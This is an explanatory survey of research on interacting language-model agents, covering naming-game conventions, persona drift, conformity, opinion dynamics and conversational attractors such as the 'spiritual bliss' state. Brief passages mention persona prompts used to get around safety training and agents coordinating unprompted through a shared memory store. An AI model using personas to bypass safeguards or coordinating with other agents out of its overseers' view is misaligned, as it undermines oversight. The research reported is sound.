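# Emergent dynamics and coalition formation among interacting language-model agents

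## Language-model agents, persona prompts and group-level patterns

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. A language-model agent is a model run with its own instructions and history. Its replies go to other agents or to an environment that responds. Developers connect agents into groups that debate questions, divide up work, or play games.

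Groups of language-model agents can settle on shared words, fall into recurring kinds of conversation, follow some members more than others, or split into subgroups, often without being instructed to. Agents built from the same model with similar prompts also resemble one another before they interact, so much of the research involves distinguishing the agents' influence on one another from this initial similarity.

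### How a conversation runs

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, describe an agent as a fixed persona, a changing memory and an underlying model. A persona prompt is a set of instructions that gives the agent its identity. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave each agent a name, gender, age, pronouns, occupation, personality traits and personal values. Persona prompts can also be less detailed. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, assigned two agents to support or oppose a position on a controversial topic, gave each reasons for its side, opened with a neutral statement and let them debate for 20 turns.

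In either case, an agent receives its instructions and the history, the model samples a reply, and the reply joins the history that the other agents read. A small example with invented numbers shows the effect of this feedback. Agents A and B must agree to meet at the library or the café, and neither agent's prompt favours either place.

- Turn 1: A names the library with probability 0.5.
- Turn 2: B reads the message and names the same place with probability 0.9.
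- Turn 3: A reads both messages. If they match, A repeats the place with probability 0.95. If they differ, A picks either with probability 0.5.

When turn 1 produced "library", the chance of "library" at turn 3 is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905. When turn 1 produced "café", the chance is 0.095. The two places come out equally often over many runs, but within any one run the first random draw largely determines the third reply. If each reply depended only on the instructions, the chance would be 0.5 whatever happened at turn 1.

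A process like this is a stochastic dynamical system, which *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) defines by a transition probability ν(s<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>), the probability of the next state given the present one. The state must contain everything the next step depends on. In the example, the state is the whole transcript rather than just the latest message, because A's third reply depends on whether B's message matched A's own earlier one. The fixed instructions and the order of turns are part of the rules.

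What the state includes varies with the design. Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, model a network in which one randomly chosen agent at a time writes a new response. Its context holds only its fixed initial prompt, its own current response and its neighbours' current responses, so the state is the set of current responses. If agents share files or a database, the state includes those too, because agents that exchange no messages may still be in contact through them. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents whose prompts never mentioned other agents read one another's intermediate results in a store that the prompt described as their own. With GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, this happened in 50 of 50 simulated worlds under one ordinary workspace instruction and in 1 of 50 under another.

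### Emergence in a modest sense

Here, we call a group pattern emergent if no single prompt specifies it and it disappears when the interaction is removed. This is close to how Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) use the term in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, where they ask whether purely local interactions produce coordination across a population without a central authority.

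Flint Ashery and colleagues had language-model agents play a naming game. A program picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. Both agents' scores rise if the letters match and fall otherwise. Each agent's prompt includes a record of its last five encounters but no mention of a population. The researchers ran the game with Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every population settled on a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 populations had done so by the fifteenth round.

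With an empty memory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no detectable preference among the ten letters, so 24 of them would practically never agree without interacting. In a variant that used the full alphabet, populations converged on "A", but this agreement needs no interaction because individual agents already chose "A" overwhelmingly at their first move.

Some letters also won far more often than others, even with models whose agents had tested as unbiased. A version with two names, M and Q, showed why. After one particular sequence of two failed encounters, agents chose M with probability 0.848. After the same sequence with the letters exchanged, they chose Q with probability only 0.451. This asymmetry was present in the individual model but appeared only in response to certain memories, which agents acquired through play. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent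 systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) tabulated a model's choice probabilities for every possible memory and used the table to simulate populations. The simulations closely matched runs with the real model. Interaction could amplify an individual preference, create one where none was measurable, or reverse it. For example, Llama 3.1 agents offered the words "straight" and "gay" individually preferred "straight", yet populations of six or more converged on "gay". The group outcome follows from individual responses and the histories that agents create for one another, so testing agents one at a time with empty memories misses it.

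Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that even this much has happened. They described the game to 14 models, most of which recognised it as a coordination game and stated that repeating a successful choice is optimal. The scientific literature on such games is probably in the training data, so the agents may be reproducing its results. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that the tested models took the game to have two players. Agents that locked in their first success would block agreement across the population, since different pairs succeed first with different letters. A small committed minority could also overturn an established convention, which would not be expected if the agents were following a memorised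 script. The reply is persuasive about the path a population takes, but it leaves open where the individual habits come from. The agents may well have learned from text to repeat what worked, and the modest definition allows for that.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Writers on agent groups use "stable" for three properties that are easy to confuse.

An agent is stable if, after many turns, it keeps the persona its prompt assigned, meaning its character, opinions and manner. An agent that departs from this persona shows persona drift.

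A conversation is stable when it stays in one state, or a narrow range of states, and returns there after a small disturbance. Such a state is called an attractor. Two agents can both lose their personas and still settle into a very stable conversation in which they keep thanking each other.

A group is stable when no member would prefer to leave it for another group or to act alone. This definition comes from the theory of coalitions, which are subgroups whose members have closer ties or commitments to one another than to the rest. Stability in this sense depends on what the alternatives offer each member, not on how steady anyone's behaviour looks.

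Averages make the confusion worse. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) notes that if half the agents play A and half play B in every round, the average stays constant even when every agent switches every time. In the paper's ten-round games between two agents, Qwen 2.5 7B agents that could not send messages changed their action at all nine opportunities in 91.5% of cases.

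### Likeness without influence

When several agents make the same choice, they may have persuaded one another, or they may share training, a prompt or some item of input that leads each of them separately to the same answer. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows how strong the second effect can be in two recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most published experiments on interacting agents used models that are older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, and their numbers are established only for the models named.

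Ezaki and colleagues formed each group from four separate calls to one model, with no communication between them. Each call had to choose whether to participate in an activity, and the group did best when a third of its members took part. Four independent agents that each participate with probability 1/3 are unanimous in (1/3)⁴ + (2/3)⁴ of cases, about 21%. When the four prompts contained the same long random identifier, 91% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of Gemini groups were unanimous. The models' choices fitted a simple rule of treating the identifier as a number and participating if it falls in the lowest third of its range. Agents that apply this rule to the same identifier all make the same choice. The average participation rate stayed close to one third throughout, so checking only the average would not have revealed the problem. Adding an instruction to choose at random and independently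 of the others lowered unanimity to 61% and 69%, still well above the 21% expected from independent choices.

Using different models does not reliably prevent correlated choices. In an exploratory comparison on identical identifiers, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models agreed with one another in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with the 53% expected if they had chosen independently.

The most direct remedy is to run the agents alone and see how much of the pattern remains. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) used eight copies of Qwen3-122B. Half received one private briefing on a budget question and half received another, and the copies then talked in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after the conversations, each copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. The study measured drift as the sum of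 the absolute changes in the five trait scores. Two other conditions used the same briefings but no conversation. In one, the copies did nothing between the questionnaires. In the other, each copy wrote privately, with as many calls to the model as in the conversations.

| Condition | Mean drift, grant scenario | Mean drift, workforce scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing only | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| Briefing and private writing | 1.450 | 1.425 |
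| Briefing and conversation | 1.680 | 1.625 |

Conversation raised drift by about 0.92 over the briefing alone, a clear effect in both scenarios. Private writing alone produced roughly three quarters of that rise, and the difference between conversation and private writing is not statistically significant (p = 0.14 and 0.39). Without the private-writing condition, the entire rise would have looked like social influence. Most of it seems to come from having a long self-generated history, whether or not others contributed to it. The copies in the briefing-only row had no new experience, and their drift is sampling noise in the questionnaire, which vanished at temperature zero.

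Zheng and colleagues also conclude that researchers should count runs rather than agents as observations, because agents that share a history are not independent. In their data, eight agents from one run could provide as little information as about four independent agents.

Replacing the partner's message isolates its effect on a single decision. Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions from their games, keeping the past fixed and changing only the current message. The agent received its own text attributed to the partner, unrelated filler, or nothing, among other variants. If the action probabilities are the same with filler as with the real message, the message's content did not influence that decision. A record of who wrote to whom shows only that an agent received a message, not whether the message influenced it. Liu and colleagues draw this distinction in theory, between exposure (which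 messages an agent has received) and influence (how much those messages affect what it then states).

Replay experiments need a control because the same prompt does not always yield the same reply. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) rewrote one player's speeches in a game of discussion and voting, and compared the result with unchanged replays. The model, deepseek-chat, can vary its answer to an identical prompt even at temperature zero, so only a difference larger than that variation counts as an effect of the rewriting.

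Researchers repeat whole experiments with different seeds, the numbers that start the random draws, to see whether a result recurs. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compares several ways of coordinating agents on the same tasks. Differences in success rate ranged from −3 to +18 percentage points, but the largest appeared with one seed and not the other. With both seeds pooled, no difference was significant.

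### Entropy, mutual information and shuffled data

All these comparisons need a measure of how closely two agents' behaviour is linked. The usual one comes from information theory. The entropy of a variable X is its average uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin 0. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

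I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. If two fair coins land independently, the pair has four equally likely outcomes, so the joint entropy is 2 bits. The mutual information is then 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits, which means that seeing one coin doesn't help predict the other. If the coins always land the same way, the pair has only two possible outcomes and the joint entropy is 1 bit. The mutual information is then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, and either coin can be predicted with certainty from the other.

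The coins could share 1 bit of mutual information because one copies the other or because a hidden mechanism sets both, as the shared identifier did for GPT-6 Sol. Mutual information measures association, so it cannot distinguish a confound from direct influence.

The estimate also comes out too high in short records. If two independent fair coins are each tossed twice, there is a 1/4 chance that both show one head and one tail. The two records then either match or mirror each other exactly, so the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise it is 0. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the true value is zero. This bias matters in practice because conversations between agents are often short.

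Researchers can shuffle data to see how large an estimate chance alone would produce. Shuffled data are one kind of null model, meaning data altered or simulated so that the effect under test is absent. Riedl had groups of ten agents, which ran on GPT-4.1 in the main experiments, guess numbers that should add up to a hidden target. The agents exchanged no messages and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. One shuffle mixes up which agent made which guess, so that no agent keeps a consistent role, such as always guessing low. The other shifts the agents' series of guesses in time relative to one another, which preserves the pattern within each series but breaks the alignment between them. A measured value well above the shuffled ones is unlikely to be due to chance patterns in short records.

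All ten agents react to the same announcement, so shifting their time series relative to one another removes the similarity caused by that shared signal as well as any caused by the agents adjusting to one another. Beating this null model therefore shows that the agents' moves are aligned in time, but not what aligned them. As a further check, Riedl compared the groups with a baseline that has no synergy between agents, meaning no information that is available only from several agents together.

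## Whether agents keep their personas and opinions in a group

Researchers can find out whether a discussion changed an agent by questioning it privately before and after. In persona drift, an agent stops behaving like its assigned persona. For example, an agent told to play a curt ship's captain might start with short orders but give long, friendly advice twenty turns later. An agent conforms when it adopts the majority's position, such as when it privately opposes a tariff but supports it after four others have spoken in favour. In impersonation, an agent takes on someone else's identity, as when an agent with a Brazilian persona begins a message "As the agent from Japan".

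Agents can change their answers to match a group for different reasons, and the reason can't be identified from the changed answer alone. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues distinguish informational conformity, where an agent treats the others' answers as evidence about what is true, from normative conformity, where it agrees to avoid conflict or gain acceptance.

To measure drift, researchers usually put the same probe questions to an agent at several points in a conversation. *SPASM* (2026) converts each answer r into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and computes its distance from the answer the agent gave before the conversation began:

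Drift<sub>t</sub> = d<sub>cos</sub>(emb(r<sub>t</sub>), emb(r<sub>0</sub>))

The cosine distance d<sub>cos</sub> is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Two random samples from an unchanged agent differ, as the idle copies did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, so a score above 0 does not by itself establish drift.

### Five national personas in a debate

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, ran an early test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model now several generations old. They gave agents national personas and asked them survey questions about international relations. They excluded agents whose first private answer did not fit their country's survey results. The rest discussed the question in groups of five, with a chat manager choosing who spoke next. Each agent then answered again in private. The table gives the share of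 agents whose private answer changed after a debate.

| Opinions before the debate | Agents with a minority opinion | Agents with the most common opinion |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | – | 29.0% |
| Four against one | 53.5% | 46.4% |
| Three against two | 58.9% | 54.4% |
| Three, one and one | 75.8% | 53.9% |
| All five differ | 81.2% | – |

More than half of the lone dissenters changed their answer, but agents in the majority of four changed theirs nearly as often, and 29% of agents changed theirs in groups where nobody disagreed. Much of this wavering therefore has little to do with conforming to a majority. Some of it is what Baltaji and colleagues call confabulation. After debates, 15.59% of the final private opinions matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything any agent had said.

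Agents impersonated another nationality more often when told to debate (3.12% of messages) than when told to collaborate (0.26%), even though the debate prompt directed them to stand firm in their beliefs and keep their personas. Confabulation was also less common in collaboration, at 8.85%. The search for impersonation looked only for phrases of the form "As an X agent" with the wrong nationality, so it probably missed some cases. Agents most often switched right after a message that mentioned a nationality from outside the group, which suggests that recent text influenced the agents more than the persona prompt did.

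Debate did help on one measure, since the agent that opened the discussion abandoned its private opinion less often in debates than in collaborations. Openers sometimes changed their opinion even though nobody else had spoken and they had seen only a list of the other participants' identities. They did so more often when the group's private opinions were more diverse. Baltaji and colleagues describe this as conformity to perceived peer pressure. It shows that a description of the group can be enough to change an agent's answer.

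### How instructions fade

A persona can also weaken when the agents have nothing to argue about. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a model chat for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. One copy might be told to always reply in French and the other to respond with lots of joy. Afterwards, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a probe question and had the agent answer again. A short program scored the answer, for instance by the probability that it was in French. The probes did not disturb the conversation because it had already ended.

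Li and colleagues found that across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instructions less and less. It also began to follow its partner's instructions, which it could infer only from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 drifted too. The researchers repeated the test with a partner that had no system prompt and concluded that the partner's instructions did not cause the drift.

Li and colleagues suggest that the drift comes from attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs all earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The weights sum to one, so attention to later text leaves less for the system prompt. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the prompt's share of attention stayed almost level while the agent was writing and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention were spread evenly, that share would have declined smoothly as the text grew. Li and colleagues present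 the link to drift as a hypothesis, since they observed only that the two occur together. A method that boosts attention to the system prompt lends the hypothesis some support, because it kept agents closer to their instructions. It also reduced performance less than two alternatives did.

### The Assistant Axis

Developers train chat models to play a default character, a helpful assistant, and a persona prompt directs the model away from it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this default inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and kept the answers that another model judged to be in character. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activations over these answers to get one vector. The Assistant Axis is the model's average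 activation in its default character minus the average of the role vectors. Projecting the activations from any later reply onto this axis gives a number that is high when the model's internal state resembles the default.

Moving a model's activations along this direction also changes its behaviour. When prompted to be an economist, Qwen named its developer, but it claimed to have been born in São Paulo after the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant end.

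Lu and colleagues then followed conversations of up to 15 turns, in which other models played the user and the tested model had no persona prompt. The tested model stayed near its default in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. The model's position therefore depended mostly on the latest message and less on its earlier position. An apparent gradual drift may be a series of fresh responses to a partner whose messages are changing.

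The researchers also found a way to hold a model in place, which they call activation capping. If h is the activation vector, v the axis (taken here to have length one) and τ a chosen minimum, the program replaces h at several layers by

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

With τ = 3 and a projection ⟨h, v⟩ of 1, the minimum is −2, so the program adds 2v and the projection becomes 3. A projection already above 3 doesn't change. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to get around safety training, without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. But it protects only the default character. Agents in a group often have other personas, and a push towards the Assistant would probably make those harder to keep.

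### Conventions and committed minorities

In the naming game, pairs of agents score by choosing the same name. The agents have no personas, which makes the game a cleaner setting for studying conformity. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that populations of up to 200 agents converged on one name in about as many rounds as groups of 24.

In the version with two names, M and Q, the group's bias built up over the first few encounters. A Llama 3.1 70B agent with an empty memory chose M with probability 0.508, statistically indistinguishable from chance. After a success it kept its name 99.4% of the time, and after a failure it switched 97.3% of the time. These rates were nearly the same for both names, so second choices were still balanced. By the third encounter, agents' responses to mixed memories had raised the probability of M to 0.563. From then on, agents succeeded with M more often and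 repeated it, until the population converged on M.

Flint and colleagues found that the favoured word wins more often in larger populations and, once the population is large enough, wins every time there is consensus. Two agents were enough for Llama 3.1 with the words "short" and "tall", while Qwen QwQ-32B needed roughly 10,000 for "Black" and "White". In small populations, chance early on can still decide which word wins. The favoured word also depends on the model. For "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi-4 populations settled on "her", and GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his", although individual agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences.

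A committed minority, a set of agents that always uses the other name, can overturn an established convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one name, added committed agents, and looked for the smallest share that converted everyone else. The share ranged from 2% in Llama 3 70B populations (one agent out of 48) to a majority of 67% in Llama 2 70B populations. It took more committed agents to replace the naturally favoured name than to replace its rival. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name even without committed agents. Comparable experiments with people support a threshold of about 25%, but there is no single threshold for these models.

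A minority can also spread its way of talking further than its views. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi et al., 2026) placed persistently biased agents among neutral ones and found that the agents' rhetoric became strongly aligned even where their numerical opinions moved only moderately. A measure based on wording alone would overstate how many agents had changed their minds.

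### Opinion dynamics

The naming game rewards agreement. In most discussions agents have no such incentive, and yet their opinions usually converge. Opinion dynamics is the study of how opinions change as people, or agents, respond to one another. Its classical models represent an opinion as a number and an update as a weighted average. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, agent i's next opinion is

x<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = γ Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>j</sub>(t) + (1 − γ) x<sub>i</sub>(0)

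The weights w<sub>ij</sub> sum to one and measure how much agent i listens to each agent j. The susceptibility γ is the weight the agent gives to their opinions rather than to its own starting opinion. An agent that starts at 20 on a scale of 100, with γ = 0.8 and peers averaging 80, moves to 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68. With γ = 1, the starting opinion drops out of the formula, which becomes the older DeGroot model.

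He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, fitted these models to conversations and found average susceptibilities above 80%. Qwen2.5 agents held on to their own opinions more than the other agents did, and the models fitted Mistral Large agents worst. Taken at face value, the high susceptibilities suggest that the agents are very open to persuasion.

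Other experiments suggest that agents may not keep their opinions in a group. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) found that agents tended to agree with the statement under discussion, and with each other, regardless of their initial opinions or how the researchers framed the statement. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2024) saw groups converge on the scientifically correct view, which they attributed to the models' own bias towards accuracy.

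The weighted-average model is also easy to refute, because a weighted average can never lie outside the range of the opinions that went into it. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that groups from some model families do leave the range of their initial opinions. Something other than the members' stated views must be influencing them, and the obvious candidate is the opinion that the model acquired in training.

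### Separating peers from training

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, measured this pull. Two agents received opinions between −2 and +2 on one of twelve statements and exchanged arguments for five rounds. The main part of the researchers' model explains agent i's shift after a round as

α (x<sub>j</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>) + β (b − x<sub>i</sub>)

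where x<sub>j</sub> is the partner's opinion and b is the model's own default on the topic. If both agents start at +2, the first term is zero, so a move towards +1 cannot come from disagreement with the partner. Wording each statement both positively and negatively separates the default from a habit of agreeing with anything, and a further term covers attachment to the first speaker's opinion. The strengths α and β fade over the rounds.

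For most of the six models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the model's default opinion had the largest effect on an agent's opinion, and the partner had the second largest. The inferred defaults largely matched the models' answers when questioned alone, and opinions had mostly settled after one or two rounds. Brockers and colleagues also fine-tuned one model, Mixtral, on messages expressing a particular view of climate change. The opinion on which its conversations converged shifted accordingly, which is strong evidence that training had determined it. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports the same tendency in group outcomes. The majority position that a group reached usually matched the underlying model's answer to a direct question, even though the agents had started with different evidence and positions.

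Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, turned the distinction into a test. Start many groups from different average opinions m<sub>0</sub> and see where they end. If p is the model's default and κ is the strength of its pull, the final average is

m* = (1 − κ) m<sub>0</sub> + κ p

Plotting each group's final average opinion against its initial average gives a slope of 1 − κ. The slope is 1 if groups average their members' opinions and 0 if every group ends at p wherever it began.

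On debatable matters such as remote work and nuclear power, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro all gave slopes near 1. On the claim that the Earth is flat, every model but Gemini moved back towards its default. That default is at the end of the scale, which could distort the result, so Yang added facts with answers in the middle, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface that water covers. Qwen 3.7 Max groups ended at about 71 whether they started at 15 or at 90, while DeepSeek and Gemini groups kept their starting average. Yang concludes that Chuang and colleagues' accuracy bias holds only for settled facts and only in some models.

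Even when a model does average its opinion with a peer's, it may not be responding to the peer socially. Yang compared the effect of a peer's opinion with that of an impersonal number. DeepSeek's answer moved 0.47 points for each point of change in the peer's opinion and 0.50 for each point of change in the number, while Claude's moved 0.11 and 0.09. Because the two effects were similar, both models seem to have treated the peer's opinion as one more piece of evidence.

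The remaining possibility is that agents would change their opinions without any discussion. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte tested this in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026). Groups of ten agents discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. After each round, the agents rated six statements, from which the researchers computed each agent's opinion as a number between −1 and +1. In a control condition, the agents answered the same questions but neither read nor wrote any discussion statements.

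Claude Opus 5 agents with moderately opinionated personas, such as a rural mechanic sceptical of electric cars, converged about as much without discussion as with it, so their convergence is not evidence of persuasion. The standard deviation of their opinions fell from 0.47 to 0.16 in discussion and to 0.14 in the control without discussion. Among GPT-4.1 agents, it fell to 0.34 with discussion but rose to 0.60 without it.

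In all five models tested, every agent with a strongly committed persona, such as a climate scientist who considers subsidies a moral necessity, stayed on its assigned side when there was no discussion, but some left that side when there was.

| Model | Agents still on their assigned side after discussion | Average movement, with discussion | Average movement, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
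| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.26 |

This is the best evidence here that a group can persuade agents to abandon their assigned opinions, and the effect is large for Claude Opus 5. However, as Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues acknowledge, the control removes the agents' own writing along with their peers' statements, so it cannot separate the effects of the two. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, private writing alone accounted for most of the drift. The smaller differences in the table are also uncertain because each model had only three to five runs.

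The effects of training and peers can also reinforce each other. According to *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), a slight individual bias combined with conformity can lock a group into one answer when there is little randomness in the agents' replies. Mixing different kinds of agents makes this less likely, but giving agents different personas may not provide enough variety. In the 1,280 simulations of *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, assigning roles to agents changed how individuals revised their beliefs about medical treatments but barely affected the consensus. Adding models fine-tuned as specialists more than doubled the shift in consensus.

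### Comparison with human groups

People also conform, so convergence among agents is unusual only if it exceeds or differs from human conformity. In classic conformity experiments, a single ally greatly reduces the pressure on a dissenter. In Baltaji and colleagues' study, however, 59% of agents with one ally changed their answer, compared with 53% of those who stood alone. In the *DEBATE* (2025) benchmark, which compares simulated discussions with human ones, agent groups converged more than human groups did in both private and public opinions, and partners influenced agents more than they influenced people. Fine-tuning on the human data made the agents' messages more like human ones in features such as length, but did not bring their stances closer to those of the people they simulated.

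*Personas in Groups* compares language models with human players of Dungeons & Dragons, a role-playing game in which players improvise a story in character. It uses 985 human games as a baseline and has language models replay seven of them with the same characters, opening scene and order of turns. The games had five to seven players and ran for 69 to 502 turns. On text-based measures, the agents were less creative and more cohesive than the human players, and simple persona prompts did not close the gap. The paper calls these results preliminary, and seven games is a small sample. The agents' text may also be more cohesive because one model wrote every part, while several people contribute to a human game.

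In groups of people and agents, this likeness can influence the people. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the proportion of agents in groups that had to develop common expressions. With few agents, people led the group to a consensus. An intermediate proportion disrupted agreement. With many agents, consensus was strong again, but on the agents' more abstract expressions. The agents chose similar words from the start and changed little from round to round, so they acted much like a committed minority without being told to. People at first resisted expressions from partners they believed were AI, but gradually adopted them.

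## Attractor states in long conversations

When two agents must keep talking after they have run out of things to say, they often end up repeatedly exchanging farewells, single emoji or the same paragraph. Researchers call these endings attractors. The term comes from dynamical systems theory, where it has a stricter meaning than an ending that many conversations share.

### Fixed points, cycles and basins

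Suppose a rule turns the present state of a system into the next one. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. A limit cycle is a loop of states that the system visits in order, such as A, B, A, B. Either is an attractor only if the system moves towards it from nearby states. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states that lead to it.

Under the rule "halve the number and add 5", the fixed point is 10. A system that starts at 0 moves to 5, 7.5 and 8.75, and one that starts at 30 moves to 20, 15 and 12.5. If something pushes the system from 10 to 14, it moves back to 12, 11 and 10.5. Under the rule "copy the number", a system at 10 also stays at 10, but if something pushes it to 14, it stays at 14. Records of the two systems sitting at 10 look identical, so an observer can tell which one has an attractor only by seeing how they respond to a push.

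If a conversation has an attractor, runs with different openings should reach the same state, stay there, and return to it after a disturbance. Testing for the return is especially important with language models because they readily repeat text already in their context, so a loop might persist only because the agents are copying that text.

Conversations fit the theory imperfectly. Replies are partly random, so an attractor has to be a region where the conversation spends most of its time, not a single point. The transcript also grows with every turn, so the full state never repeats. Researchers therefore track some feature of the latest messages, such as their topic or embedding, but two conversations that match on that feature may still continue differently.

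### Repeated paraphrasing

The theory applies most directly when a model sees nothing but the text it has to transform. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. If P is the model's paraphrasing step, then

T<sub>n+1</sub> = P(T<sub>n</sub>)

The main experiments used 1,000 English sentences and eight models, including GPT-4o and several from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Although a sentence can be phrased in many ways, repeated paraphrasing usually settled into an alternation between two versions. In GPT-4o mini's paraphrases of a sentence about the US Senate, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8 and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9.

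Wang and colleagues scored this with the normalised edit distance d, which is 0 for identical texts and 1 for completely different ones. The score τ is 1 minus the average distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so a high τ is not enough to establish a cycle. The further evidence is that, when all pairs of rounds are compared, texts two rounds apart resemble each other more than neighbouring texts do.

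The cycle has length two because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and a model that strongly favors each as the rewording of the other tends to keep alternating between them. Wang and colleagues found that the models' next paraphrase became more predictable over the rounds, as did the previous text given the next one. When they required each new version to differ from both of the last two, the cycle had length three, as this explanation predicts. Other reversible tasks, such as polishing a text or translating it back and forth, also produced two-step cycles, with τ between 0.65 and 0.87.

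The researchers disturbed the process by editing 5% of the text after each round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66 and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. The cycle also persisted when the researchers switched randomly among four prompts or alternated among four models. Of the research on language-model attractors discussed here, these experiments come closest to testing whether a system returns to its attractor after a disturbance, but the edits continued every round, and a clean test would disturb the text only once.

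In each round, the model produced ten candidate paraphrases and the program kept the most probable one. This selection probably strengthened the cycles, which weakened when the program kept a random candidate instead. There is less reason to expect exact cycles in a conversation, where an agent normally sends the first reply it samples and its partner can bring in something new.

### The "spiritual bliss" state

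The best-known conversational attractor is described in the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on its tests of the model. Anthropic connected two copies of the model with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". The copies typically discussed consciousness, then thanked each other profusely, and then moved on to spiritual or poetic language, emoji and nearly empty messages. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that nobody had trained the model for it.

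The card contains several figures that are easy to mix up.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 90–100% | Open-ended conversations that quickly turned to consciousness or the models' own existence |
| "Most" | Open-ended conversations that had reached themes such as cosmic unity by turn 30 |
| About 13% | Automated tests with an assigned task or role in which the model entered the bliss state within 50 turns |

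The first figure is sometimes mistaken for the frequency of bliss. Ko and Geiping, for example, write that more than 90% of conversations went through the whole progression. The card does not support that claim, and its word counts suggest a lower number. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average, but the most widespread emoji appeared in 65.5% of them and the folded-hands emoji in 42.5%. Averages can also mislead here, since one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

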